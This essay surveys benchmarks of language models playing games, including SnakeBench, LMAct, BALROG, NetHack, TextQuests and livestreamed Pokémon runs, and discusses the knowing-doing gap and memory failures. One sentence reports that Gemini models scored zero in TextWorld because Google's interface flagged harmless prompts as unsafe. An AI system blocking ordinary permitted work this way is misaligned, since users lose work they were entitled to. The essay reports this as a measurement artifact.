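Lin and colleagues use prompts that teach strategies from human experts and divide each decision into smaller questions, and a program checks every answer. One of their eight games is Surround, a relative of Snake in which both players leave growing walls behind them. The model has to report the contents of the four neighbouring cells, list the possible moves, and work out whether each leads to a path of at least ten empty cells. A wrong answer to the first question suggests that the model misread the board, while a wrong answer to the last suggests poor planning.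 Even with this help, GPT-4o scored only 0.52 out of 1 on the intermediate questions across all eight games. SnakeBench saves the score and full history of each game but doesn't check the model's reasoning, so finding out why a snake crashed means reading what the model wrote.

### Worm Arena and other descendants

ARC Prize released SnakeBench's code, and the later documentation still describes the same basic game and Elo ratings. Users can change the board size, the number of apples and the maximum number of rounds, and can run many games in parallel. When a model's reply is unclear, the harness plays a random valid move.

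Mark Barney, a video game producer, added the code to *ARC-AGI Explainer*, his website for exploring ARC-AGI. The site's version, Worm Arena, offers live matches, replays and a page that shows the rules and prompt. Its modified copy of the code, VoynichLabs' *LLM Snake Arena*, requests detailed reasoning summaries from OpenAI's and xAI's models. Barney paused active development in February 2026 but kept the site running.

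Worm Arena also has a leaderboard based on TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed from Elo for its Xbox games. As Graepel and Herbrich (2006) explain, TrueSkill explicitly accounts for draws and tracks the uncertainty in each player's rating. Both features suit SnakeBench, where o3-mini drew as many games as it lost and some models played far fewer games than others.

Researchers have also trained models on a very similar game. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) trains small models to play with two snakes and five apples on a 7-by-7 board, using a prompt much like SnakeBench's. It compares them with larger models that had no such training, and tests the largest of these with limits of 200 and 4,096 tokens per reply to see whether poor play comes from a lack of ability or too little room to reason. A model trained this way could do well in SnakeBench without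 being any better at unfamiliar games.

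## Can models learn to act from expert demonstrations placed in their prompt?

A language model may play a simple game badly because it is unable to play, or because the prompt explains very little and the model misunderstood it. Ruoss and colleagues built LMAct in late 2024 to find out which, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The prompt contains recordings of expert play, and the model has to infer what the expert was doing and continue in the same way, which is called in-context imitation learning. If thin prompts were the main problem, a few hundred expert games should have largely fixed it.

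Earlier researchers had found that putting hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt improved results on tasks with a single question and answer, and by 2024 some models could process a million tokens at once. This gave some reason to hope that models could learn to act from expert demonstrations in their prompt.

### Six tasks and their experts

| Task | What the model sees | Where the demonstrations come from | Score |
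|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, an Atari shooting game | Screen images | The 256 best recordings from late in an agent's training | Points in the game |
| Chess | Typed board, position code, list of moves or image | The chess program Stockfish at full strength, with 50 milliseconds per move | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss |
| Crosswords, 7 by 7 | Typed grid and clues | The solution, one word at a time in random order | 1 per correct word, −1 for a wrong one |
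| Cheetah run | 17 numbers for the body's position and speed | The 1,000 best recordings of a trained agent | Reward for running |
| Grid world | Typed map, coordinates or image | A shortest path to the target | 1 for reaching the target |
| Tic-tac-toe | Typed board or image | Perfect play, found by searching all continuations | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss |

Most of these tasks are easy versions. The chess opponent is Stockfish at its weakest level (an Elo of about 1320), and the testers weakened it further by letting it examine only one position per move. The tic-tac-toe opponent plays at random. The crosswords use only clues with the lowest difficulty rating. The cheetah task is harder because the model has to output six numbers between −1 and 1 at every step to move a simulated body. Newer benchmarks test this kind of control more fully.

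For each test episode, the harness draws demonstrations at random from a pool of up to 1,000 and places them at the top of the prompt. Each of the 100 test episodes has a different starting position from all of the demonstrations and lasts at most 100 steps. The model receives neither rules nor rewards.

Few combinations of model and task allow the maximum of 512 demonstrations. Images take up so much space that GPT-4o and o1 could fit only one Phoenix episode. Before varying the number of demonstrations, Ruoss and colleagues tried several prompts with a single demonstration. These prompts differed in whether they listed the legal moves and whether they asked for reasoning. The team then used the best prompt for each combination of model, task and way of showing the game.

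### What the models of 2024 scored

This table shows five of the eight models with one demonstration, each with its best prompt and format:

| Task | Expert or maximum | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 459.9 | not tested | 21.9 | 10.0 | not tested | 29.0 |
| Chess | 1 | −0.82 | −0.90 | −0.63 | −0.89 | −0.79 |
| Crosswords | about 10 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
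| Cheetah run | 37.4 | 10.2 | 18.0 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Grid world | 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

The expert's tic-tac-toe score is 0.85 because some games start from positions that even perfect play can only draw.

Three models solved the grid world completely, and o1-preview and o1 nearly solved the crosswords. In tic-tac-toe, only o1, with one demonstration, came close to the expert. All the models played chess badly. GPT-4o had the best score, −0.63, which means it lost at least 63 of its 100 games against a very weak opponent.

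No single model was best at everything. o1 was far ahead at tic-tac-toe and, together with o1-preview, at crosswords. Both models were among the worst at making the cheetah run, where Gemini 1.5 Pro reached about half the expert's score. Asking for reasoning also had mixed effects. It raised Claude's tic-tac-toe score from 0.14 to 0.34 when the legal moves were listed, but cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's cheetah score from 18.0 to 1.3 when they were not. A tic-tac-toe player can describe a threat in words and then block it. It is much harder to explain in words which six joint values should follow 17 measurements, so a model may do better by continuing the pattern of numbers.

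### Why random play won at Phoenix

Every model's best score beat random play on every task except Phoenix. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best on Phoenix with one demonstration, but its 42.8 points were less than a tenth of the expert's score and no better than random play.

The models kept repeating the same action. In Phoenix, holding down the fire button fires only once, and the player has to release it before firing again, so a model that chooses "fire" a hundred times in a row fires one shot. A random player fires many shots because it constantly switches between actions and releases the button by accident. In episodes without demonstrations, Ruoss and colleagues found that more than 60% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's actions belonged to streaks of a single action that lasted almost the whole episode.

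The history in the prompt probably encourages this repetition, since a model trained to predict text is likely to follow 20 identical actions with another. The testers therefore tried removing the model's own past actions from the grid world prompt. But those actions also help a model keep track of what it has done, and removing them usually made the results worse. In one setting, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.76 to 0.21.

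Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this kind of copying more directly. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models a choice of ten buttons with different average rewards and filled the prompt with repeated choices of one button. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, chose the repeated button up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-weight model did so only 14% of the time, which suggests that copying is partly a weakness of small models.

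### When more demonstrations help

In most cases, the number of demonstrations made little difference, but there were some clear exceptions. In the grid world, all three Gemini models improved steadily with more demonstrations when these used coordinates, and the two Gemini 1.5 models also did so with images. In tic-tac-toe, o1-mini and o1-preview scored 0.45 and 0.36 with one demonstration and reached the expert's level with 256. So at least some 2024 models could learn from a very long prompt.

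In other cases, more demonstrations made play worse, which Ruoss and colleagues call in-context interference. On the cheetah task, nearly every model gained from one demonstration but did worse with more than two. In the grid world with a text map, most models got worse with more demonstrations, mostly because they chose worse legal moves rather than making more illegal ones.

o1-preview is an exception. With coordinates, it solved the grid world with one demonstration, but with two or more, nearly all its actions were illegal. A limit on the length of replies could explain this. If the o1 models reach the limit while they are still reasoning, the reply comes back empty and the harness counts it as an illegal action. The limit was 8,192 tokens, and the testers had checked that this was enough with one demonstration. If longer prompts led to longer reasoning, o1-preview may have known the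 way and run out of room to give it.

The cause of the other declines is unknown, but one possible cause is the length of the prompt. A typed map lists the contents of all 144 cells at every step, so a demonstration of seven observations contains about a thousand cell labels. The same demonstration in coordinates contains 28 numbers. This explanation is consistent with the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both improved with coordinate demonstrations and declined with map demonstrations. It doesn't explain why image demonstrations, which also take up many tokens, helped the Gemini 1.5 models.

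Another possible cause is the similarity of the demonstrations. Models could easily mix up hundreds of grids that differ only in where the player and target stand. *Unable to Forget* (2025) describes a test of such confusion, in which a prompt repeatedly changes the values of 46 labels and the model must report the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of changes per label rose from 3 to 400, even though the right answers were always near the end of the prompt, where they should be easy to find. Most models were heading towards zero accuracy, though larger models declined more slowly.

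Coleman and colleagues also use the term "in-context interference" in a third experiment. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Vicuna-13B answered all questions about short stories correctly when each story had its own prompt, but only about 75% of them when eight stories shared one. Deleting the older stories improved accuracy, but summarising them did not.

Interference also occurs outside games. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), increasing the number of worked examples from 8 to 400 lowered accuracy on one set of questions from 86.3% to 82.3%, partly because the model made more formatting errors. Results on two other sets hardly changed. The model already knew these subjects well, so it had little to learn from extra examples. That explanation also fits the tic-tac-toe results, but not the cheetah results.

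### Copying a recorded game

To imitate an expert, a model first has to find the relevant part of a demonstration and reproduce the action in the right format. Ruoss and colleagues checked this with a replay test. They showed a model one episode, then replayed it and asked the model for the action at each step. The next observation always came from the recording, even if the model answered wrongly, so a mistake could not change the steps that followed.

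Most models copied demonstrations well on most tasks, which rules out some simple explanations for their failures on those tasks, such as being unable to look back at a demonstration or to write an action in the required form. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed completely at copying when tic-tac-toe was shown as images, so its poor scores there may have had little to do with strategy.

However, a model can pass the replay test by counting, without understanding the board. For example, it can copy the 12th action when it reaches the 12th observation. The test also used only one demonstration, so it doesn't measure whether models could find what they needed among 256 demonstrations. Copying isn't necessary for good play either, since o1-mini replayed episodes poorly on most tasks but matched the expert at tic-tac-toe when it had enough demonstrations.

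### Do the models know what to do?

Ruoss and colleagues attribute the poor scores partly to a knowing-doing gap, meaning that the model fails to act on knowledge it can put into words. In chess, their main example, language models can discuss openings and tactics in detail and still lose to the weakest version of Stockfish.

Chess is a doubtful example of models failing to act on what they know, however. A person who has read many chess books can know to protect the king and still play badly, because finding which of 30 legal moves protects it in a given position takes calculation. LMAct does not test whether models knew the right move before they chose a wrong one, so they could have lost many of the games because they didn't know it.

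Other losses could come from misreading the game. The grid world shows how much this matters, because the route to the target is the same in every format. These are the best scores with one demonstration:

| Model | Typed map | Coordinates | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
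| o1-mini | 0.32 | 0.92 | not tested |

Claude could clearly walk to a target, but it often failed when the target was shown in an image. o1-mini struggled with text maps, perhaps for the same reason that models misread the text board in SnakeBench. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with maps than with coordinates, so no format was best for every model. Testing with only one format would have changed how the models ranked.

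The wording of the prompt matters too. In chess, GPT-4o scored −0.63 when the prompt listed the moves so far but included neither a list of legal moves nor a request for reasoning. Adding the request for reasoning lowered its score to −0.97, so Ruoss and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what the models could do. They also didn't test explaining the game in words instead of giving demonstrations. LMAct therefore shows that demonstrations usually failed to make up for a prompt that explained little, but the models might have succeeded with a better prompt.

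A fair test of the knowing-doing gap has to establish what the model knows when it acts, which Schmied and colleagues did with the ten buttons. A standard method gives each button a value equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger the less often it has been tried, then presses the button with the highest value. They had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 write out this method, calculate the values and act on them. The model identified the right button in 87% of cases. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

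That is strong evidence of a gap in this model, since the right answer was in its own reply. Its specific error was to avoid buttons it hadn't tried. When the testers made sure every button had been pressed once at the start, the model played almost as well as the standard method, so it could act on what it knew about the rewards but was reluctant to explore.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for a similar gap in a 9 by 9 grid world where the player must fetch a key to open a door. They tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and estimated its beliefs about the player's position, the key and the door from the activity inside its network. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. Their measure of the gap is:

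$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

Here *q* is the model's estimated belief about the current state *s*, *T* gives the state that an action leads to, and *g* is the value of that state. *R* is the value lost by taking action *a* instead of the best action under the same belief. Suppose *q* assigns an 80% probability to the player being in one cell and 20% to another. Going right leads to a state worth 1.0 from the first cell and 0.5 from the second, so its expected value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If going right is the best action but the model goes up, which has an expected value of 0.5, then *R* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

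The average gap was 0.467 when the testers forced an immediate answer and 0.268 after the model had reasoned. After reasoning, the player's position was harder to read from the network, and the estimated beliefs were no more precise. In three cases the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway.

These averages are less direct evidence than the button experiment because both the beliefs and the values are estimates, and the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's actions after reasoning. The three blocked moves are easier to interpret, but the model gave its reports in separate queries, so it may not have used the same information when choosing its moves.

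These experiments make it likely that the knowing-doing gap is real, at least in small and medium-sized models. They don't show that it explains most of the failures in LMAct, where misread boards, unsuitable prompts and lack of skill could each cause the same bad moves.

### Better ways to use an expert

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the full LMAct benchmark on newer models, so its 2024 scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. But later research shows that several of LMAct's design choices made learning harder.

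Demonstrations chosen at random may not suit the task at hand. In the grid world, a model with a target down and to the left gains little from watching an expert go up and to the right. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) compares a fixed demonstration with ones selected for each task. Selection improved reliability across repeated runs by 20.8 points and robustness to variations of a task by 23.2 points. Each additional full demonstration added about 100,000 tokens to a run, but short, relevant excerpts at each step also helped and added almost no tokens.

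LMAct's demonstrations also show the expert's actions but not the reasons for them. Stockfish may choose a chess move because of a threat several moves away, but the model sees only the move. *LeAct* (2026) addresses this problem in training by having a model infer the reasoning behind each expert action, then learn both the reasoning and the action. In small poker games, this worked about as well as plain imitation when the model could memorise the expert's choices, and better when there were too many to memorise.

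Including the reasoning in demonstrations does not always help, however. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small models in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*. On a set of maths problems, three demonstrations with reasoning raised the score of Google's Gemma 4 from 67.7% to 77.9% but lowered that of Mistral's Ministral 3 from 87.5% to 68.1%. On AppWorld, where a model completes long tasks in a set of simulated apps, all three models gained one or two points, which is within the variation between runs.

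Training a model on the game itself works much better than putting demonstrations in its prompt. Schmied and colleagues took LMAct's tic-tac-toe game and fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. Its average score against the random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, compared with 0.85 for perfect play. It also learned to draw against a strong search program that had beaten it almost every time. The model learned the game even though it was much smaller than those that had failed at it with demonstrations in the prompt. In the button game, fine-tuning on 32,000 expert episodes brought the same model close to the expert's level.

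### Learning from one's own attempts

A model could also learn from its own attempts instead of an expert's. Ruoss and colleagues suggested adding rewards to the prompt, which would turn imitation into in-context reinforcement learning. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tried this on other tasks. After each attempt, they added the model's answer and a numerical reward to the prompt, then asked for either something new or an improvement on the best answers so far. Results improved over successive attempts at an arithmetic puzzle, creative writing and simulated science experiments. The improvement shrank when they removed the rewards or shortened the history, which suggests the models used both.

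The newest tests use models from 2026 and games that the models cannot already know. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with odd hidden rules. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while working hard achieves nothing. Each model plays a game for five or ten episodes and gets a score after each one. The learning gain is the average score in the last two or three episodes minus the average in the first two or three.

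Models can learn to act from long records of play in their prompt, at least when the records include scores and the game is played in words. Kimi K3's learning gain was 0.3 points when it started each episode without any record of earlier ones, and 16.9 points when the prompt included their full text. For Claude Opus 5, the same change turned a loss of 5.1 points into a gain of 11.4.

For Kimi K3, the full record also worked better than summaries of lessons learned. Summaries can preserve mistakes. In a game about combining ingredients, one method generalised from a single failed combination to avoiding many others, including one that would have worked. With Claude Opus 5, however, two of the summarising methods produced slightly larger gains than the full record, so the full record's advantage may depend on the model.

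Li and colleagues still found something like a knowing-doing gap, though it looks more like poor planning than a failure to act on a known answer. In a game about running a haunted inn, an agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, but filled them without planning ahead and had nowhere safe for a later guest.

Models also improved quickly on a longer game during 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI has models repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based board game, while keeping notes. In July, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported almost no learning. Even a guide containing an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, though a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed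 five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three.

These gains came from practice and notes. In July, Epoch AI said it might next give the models transcripts of expert games, but it has not yet reported results from such a test.

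## How far do models get in longer games they were not trained for?

Games in SnakeBench and LMAct are short. NetHack is far longer, and the player has to find food, choose equipment and fights, and remember things that happened thousands of moves ago. BALROG's games range from tasks that take about ten steps to NetHack, so it can show roughly where in that range a model starts to fail.

### Six games, from seconds to years

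The lengths and learning times here are rough estimates by Paglieri and colleagues:

| Game | What the player does | Turns | Time for a person to master it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows instructions such as "go to the blue ball" on a small grid | 10 | Seconds |
| TextWorld | Explores a house, cooks and collects things by typing commands | 100 | Minutes |
| Baba Is AI | Pushes word blocks around to change the rules of a puzzle | 100 | Hours |
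| MiniHack | Does short tasks built from parts of NetHack, such as mazes and fights | 100 | Hours |
| Crafter | Gathers materials, makes tools and survives in a simple relative of Minecraft | 1,000 | Hours |
| NetHack | Descends through a dungeon of more than 50 levels | 10,000 to 100,000 | Years |

Baba Is AI copies the puzzle game Baba Is You, where the rules are words on the board. If the blocks "wall", "is" and "stop" stand in a row, walls are solid. A player who pushes one of these blocks out of line can walk through walls.

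Paglieri and colleagues run each task between 5 and 25 times with different random seeds, so the levels vary. Scoring is simple in most of the games, but NetHack needed a new measure because its built-in points are a poor guide to how close a player is to winning. BALROG takes the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the agent reached, and scores the agent by how often human players who got that far went on to win. The starting level counts as 0% and a win as 100%. A score of 2% therefore means that about one in fifty human games that reached the same point ended in a win, not that the agent got through a fiftieth of the dungeon.

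This measure can overstate a reckless player's skill. People who reach a deep level have usually spent a long time preparing for it, but an agent that runs down every staircase with its starting equipment gets the same credit, even though it soon dies. Depth is also only a rough guide because, as *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out, players backtrack and explore side branches.

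### What the models of 2024 could do

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 32.6% across the six games in text and GPT-4o 32.3%, a tie within the margins of error. The smallest model, with a billion weights, averaged 6.7%. Scores varied widely between games. According to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests scoring low across the board*, GPT-4o scored 78% on BabyAI but only 33% on Crafter and 34% on Baba Is AI, where Llama 3.2 led with 44%. No model solved MiniHack's two hardest tasks. On NetHack, o1-preview had the best average at 1.57%, nearly three times the score of the next best model. The testers ran o1-preview only on NetHack to save money.

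One score had nothing to do with ability. The Gemini models got 0% in TextWorld because Google's interface flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe.

Weak exploration was the most basic problem. In one TextWorld task, the agent has to find a coin in a house. The models went back into rooms they had already searched and missed whole areas, whereas a methodical player would search each room once and keep track of the unopened doors. The harness may explain part of this, because the prompt includes only 16 observations, so a model has no record of a room it left 20 moves ago unless it has made a note of it since.

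That excuse is weaker for planning. In Boxoban, one of the unsolved MiniHack tasks, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the level impossible. The whole board is visible, and the player has to think several pushes ahead. In Crafter, models could collect wood and fight, but they didn't build shelters against the monsters that come at night. In another MiniHack task, they failed to combine what they had found, as a player could by using a wand of cold to cross a river of lava.

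BALROG's best-known examples of the knowing-doing gap also come from NetHack. Models often left the dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game, even though they said this was fatal when testers asked about it in a separate conversation.

### Did pictures make play worse?

Paglieri and colleagues concluded from the runs with pictures that vision-based decisions were a severe weakness. With pictures, GPT-4o's average fell from 32.3% to 22.6%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 21.0% to 25.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 32.6% to 35.5%.

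These averages don't cover the same games. TextWorld has no pictures, so the average with pictures covers only the other five. If each game counts equally, dropping TextWorld, where Gemini scored zero, lifts its text average to about 25.2%, so pictures made almost no difference to it. GPT-4o and Claude both scored just over 40% in TextWorld, and without that game both average about 31% in text. Pictures therefore lowered GPT-4o's average by roughly eight points and raised Claude's by four or five, so they didn't hurt image-reading models in general. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that Claude did better partly because Anthropic had trained it to operate computers, where it has to act on what is on the screen.

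### NetHack in 2026

Two years later, agents got much further in their best NetHack games. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can read and write files and run programs. The agents received BALROG's text observations and could take up to 20,000 actions per game. The researchers added a log of every observation, action and outcome, which the agents could search with code instead of keeping it all in the prompt.

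The best single game scored 25.7% on BALROG's scale, compared with 20.6% for the previous published best. The highest score overall, 40.8%, came from an easier test in which an agent plays five games in a row on the same random seed and keeps its log throughout. By the fifth game, it can look up what killed it in the first four and where things were. Agents with the log scored up to 2.2 times as high as the same kind of agent without it.

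These scores come from the best of many games, while o1-preview's 1.57% was an average, achieved without tools or a log. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the models themselves improved. Still, nothing in the 2024 results suggested that a language model could get close to 25%, even in a lucky game.

Whether practice helps in a dungeon that the agent hasn't seen is a harder question. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, had agents play ten new NetHack games per round. After each round, the same model studied its games and revised a set of saved notes, strategies and small Python programs for the next round to use. The model's weights never changed, and each game began with an empty history apart from those files. After 40 rounds of revision, the results were as follows:

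| Model | Mean NetHack points, first three rounds | Mean NetHack points, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

Singh and colleagues called only Claude Opus 5.5's score increase large enough to be reliable. The scores use NetHack's own point system, which BALROG rejected as a measure of progress, so a tripled score doesn't mean that the agent got three times as far.

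GPT-5.6 Sol's decline is interesting because the same model had done very well with this method in chess and in small versions of the board games Go and Hex. Singh and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as its gain in score on games it didn't practise on, divided by the cost of the learning:

$$P = \frac{S_T - S_0}{C_T}$$

Here *S*<sub>0</sub> and *S*<sub>T</sub> are the scores before learning and at checkpoint *T*, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the money spent on practice and revision up to then. Measured up to the point where improvement levelled off, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000 on the three board games, more than any other model. Claude Fable 5 gained 57 per $1,000, though it ended with the highest scores. In board games the player sees everything, and a game ends in a few dozen moves or so. In NetHack the player sees only part of the game and makes several thousand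 decisions, and it is much harder to work out which one caused a death. The NetHack agents also ran in different software, their makers' own coding products, so the length of the game may not be the only reason for the contrast.

### Path-finding, new arcade games and text adventures

A low score in NetHack could come from bad route-finding, bad tactics or many other causes. Nasir, James and Togelius released GameTraversalBenchmark in 2024 to test route-finding on its own. The model gets a text map and a list of places to visit, and its score depends on reaching them in few steps with few errors. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest among the ordinary language models, at about 45%, while o1, a reasoning model, scored about 68%. GVGAI-LLM, from 2025, is designed to limit the effect of memorisation. Its arcade-style games are built from short descriptions in a special language, so testers can quickly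 write games that no model has seen. Models also made basic spatial and planning mistakes in these games.

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 text adventures that the company Infocom sold in the 1980s. The player has no map, reads descriptions of places and types commands, and a game can take a person more than 30 hours. The model has no tools, but unlike in BALROG, its prompt keeps the complete history of the game, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. The model can also return to any earlier point, so dying sets it back little. Each run lasts up to 500 commands, because longer runs added hardly any progress. The score is the percentage of essential puzzles and milestones that the model completes, averaged over the games.

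Every model plays each game twice, once without help and once with the official hint booklets in the prompt. The booklets give graded, often cryptic hints rather than a list of commands to type.

| Model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% |
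| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% |

The two columns separate problems that BALROG combines. When a hint gets a model past an obstacle, the model could carry out the solution but hadn't found it. Such failures account for a large share of what the leading models missed. The weaker models gained only six to nine points from the same booklets, so the answers were of little use to models that could not connect them to their own situation.

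The hints also provide some evidence that GPT-5 had not memorised complete solutions to these games. Fans have published such solutions for decades, and some are probably in the training data. If GPT-5 could have reproduced them, the hint booklets would have added little, but its score nearly doubled with them. Partial memories may still have helped it. The scores can be compared only with an ideal walkthrough, because there is no average human score.

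The Center for AI Safety, where most of the TextQuests team works, has since tested newer models on text adventures for its AI Dashboard. In late 2025, its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Gemini 3 Pro first and Claude Opus 4.5 second on the dashboard's text index, but that index averages text-adventure scores with those from four other tests, including coding.

### Pokémon, Slay the Spire and the trouble with famous games

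The public has mostly watched language models play games on livestreams. In early 2025, Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet winning three gym badges in Pokémon Red, and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed and Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game.

These runs test whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal through an entire commercial game, which is too expensive for most benchmarks to test. One success shows that this is possible, but a single run is a poor measure of ability. Suppose a model finishes a game in one attempt out of five. If five people each stream one attempt, there is a 67% chance that at least one attempt will succeed (1 − 0.8^5). People will share the video of that success, whereas a benchmark would also report the failures.

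The harness also makes these results harder to interpret. Phan and colleagues note that the Claude and Gemini sessions often relied on path-finding tools, notepads and programs that summarised the history. If a tool turns "go to the exit" into a series of button presses, completing a cave is weak evidence that the model could have found its own way out. A developer who watches the model get stuck can also add a tool for that obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol's FireRed run is stronger evidence of the model's own ability because its harness was vision-only, so the model worked from images of the screen. The model played Slay the Spire through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by operating the computer.

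Prior knowledge is the hardest thing to correct for. FireRed's towns, caves and opponents are the same for every player, and guides to them have been online for years, so a model could have learned the route in training. Even in Slay the Spire and NetHack, where the layout changes from game to game, a model can have learned which cards work well together or which monsters it should never touch.

A game released after a model's training data ends is therefore better evidence. OpenAI's example is Slay the Spire 2, where GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised daily challenge in a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. The model's training data cannot include players' guides to the finished game. But it could include a lot about the first Slay the Spire, and a sequel keeps much of the original's design. The demonstration also covered only one daily challenge.

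A game written from scratch removes more of this advantage. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a homemade dungeon with ten rooms, where the player has to collect three keys. The hardest puzzle involves finding a handle, carrying it to a crank and using it to rotate another room. The author began testing models on the game in April 2026, and Claude Opus 5 was the first to solve it in the author's harness. The game is tiny by commercial standards, so it is striking that models failed to finish it while models elsewhere were finishing long, famous games. This is one person's test, and the harness may explain part of the difficulty.

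GPT-5.6 Sol is a similar case. In the post that listed its victories, OpenAI wrote that it had been puzzled by the model's 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are new by design. Memory settings explained part of the gap, so the contrast doesn't measure how much familiarity with a game helps. Comparing a model's results on the original Pokémon and on a version with the same rules but new maps, names and opponents, in the same harness, would measure this fairly directly.

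### Which failures have faded?

In the 2024 and 2025 tests, agents in very different games made similar mistakes. They went in circles, lost track of where they were, forgot what they had found and explored badly.

Going in circles is the same problem as the endless firing in LMAct's Phoenix. Phan and colleagues found that models became more likely to repeat old actions as the history grew, and Google's Gemini team reported the same from its Pokémon run. The best models of 2026 seem to have largely overcome this problem, since an agent permanently stuck in a loop can't finish FireRed. Results on the original Baba Is You, published in August by the software company Quesma (2026), also suggest this. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol appear to have solved every level tried, while Grok 4.5 left one unsolved. In 2024, the best model solved fewer than half of BALROG's 40 puzzles, though these differ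 from the early game levels Quesma used.

Models lost track of where they were in TextQuests even when they had all the information they needed. In the game Wishbringer, most of them couldn't get back down a cliff they had climbed, though they only had to reverse the directions in their own history. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) also reports that all the leading models struggled in the Zork I maze. Finishing FireRed from screen images requires a lot of navigation, so this weakness has probably shrunk too, as has the trouble with images that GPT-4o had in BALROG. The evidence for this improvement is weak, because it comes from one run of a game whose maps the model may have known.

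Forgetting has declined less. In Zork I, models misremembered which room they had dropped a matchbook in. Fox and colleagues found that a searchable log gave agents gains of up to 2.2 times in NetHack, which suggests that the agents of 2026 still don't keep track of such things reliably by themselves. Epoch AI's board-game test depends on the same ability, since notes are an agent's only way to keep specific facts once compaction has shortened its history.

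Saving notes and programs isn't enough either. Singh and colleagues checked whether agents that made mistakes in chess had already saved something relevant. Agents that improved little often had a useful note or program but didn't use it. Those that improved a lot usually used theirs but still made mistakes, because the advice was poor or they applied it badly. Saved material can also do harm. Claude Opus 5 had become much better at Go, but its results collapsed in the last round because of an error in a tool it had built for itself.

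Models now differ greatly in how they explore. Quesma found that Qwen3.8 27B, a fairly small model, tried to work out whole levels of Baba Is You without testing anything on the board, while some earlier Grok and Gemini Flash models made many moves with too little reasoning. Both habits hurt performance in a game whose rules the player has to discover, and more so in NetHack, where a careless experiment can end the game. The best NetHack game that Fox and colleagues recorded stopped well short of a win, even though the agent could replay the same dungeon seed.

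## How well do language models control a body without being trained for it?

In a grid world, the command "right" moves the player exactly one cell, but a legged robot has to move many joints by the correct amounts to take a single step, and keep adjusting them so that it doesn't fall over. An embodied agent, which controls a real or simulated body, therefore needs both high-level and low-level control. High-level control is choosing actions such as "go to the table" or "pick up the cup", and low-level control is producing the motions that carry them out, for example by setting the force of each motor.

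### Why planning is easier than moving

Language models start with an advantage in high-level control. People have written many instructions for household chores, so a model can list sensible steps for fetching a cup. Far less text describes the joint forces that keep a humanoid upright.

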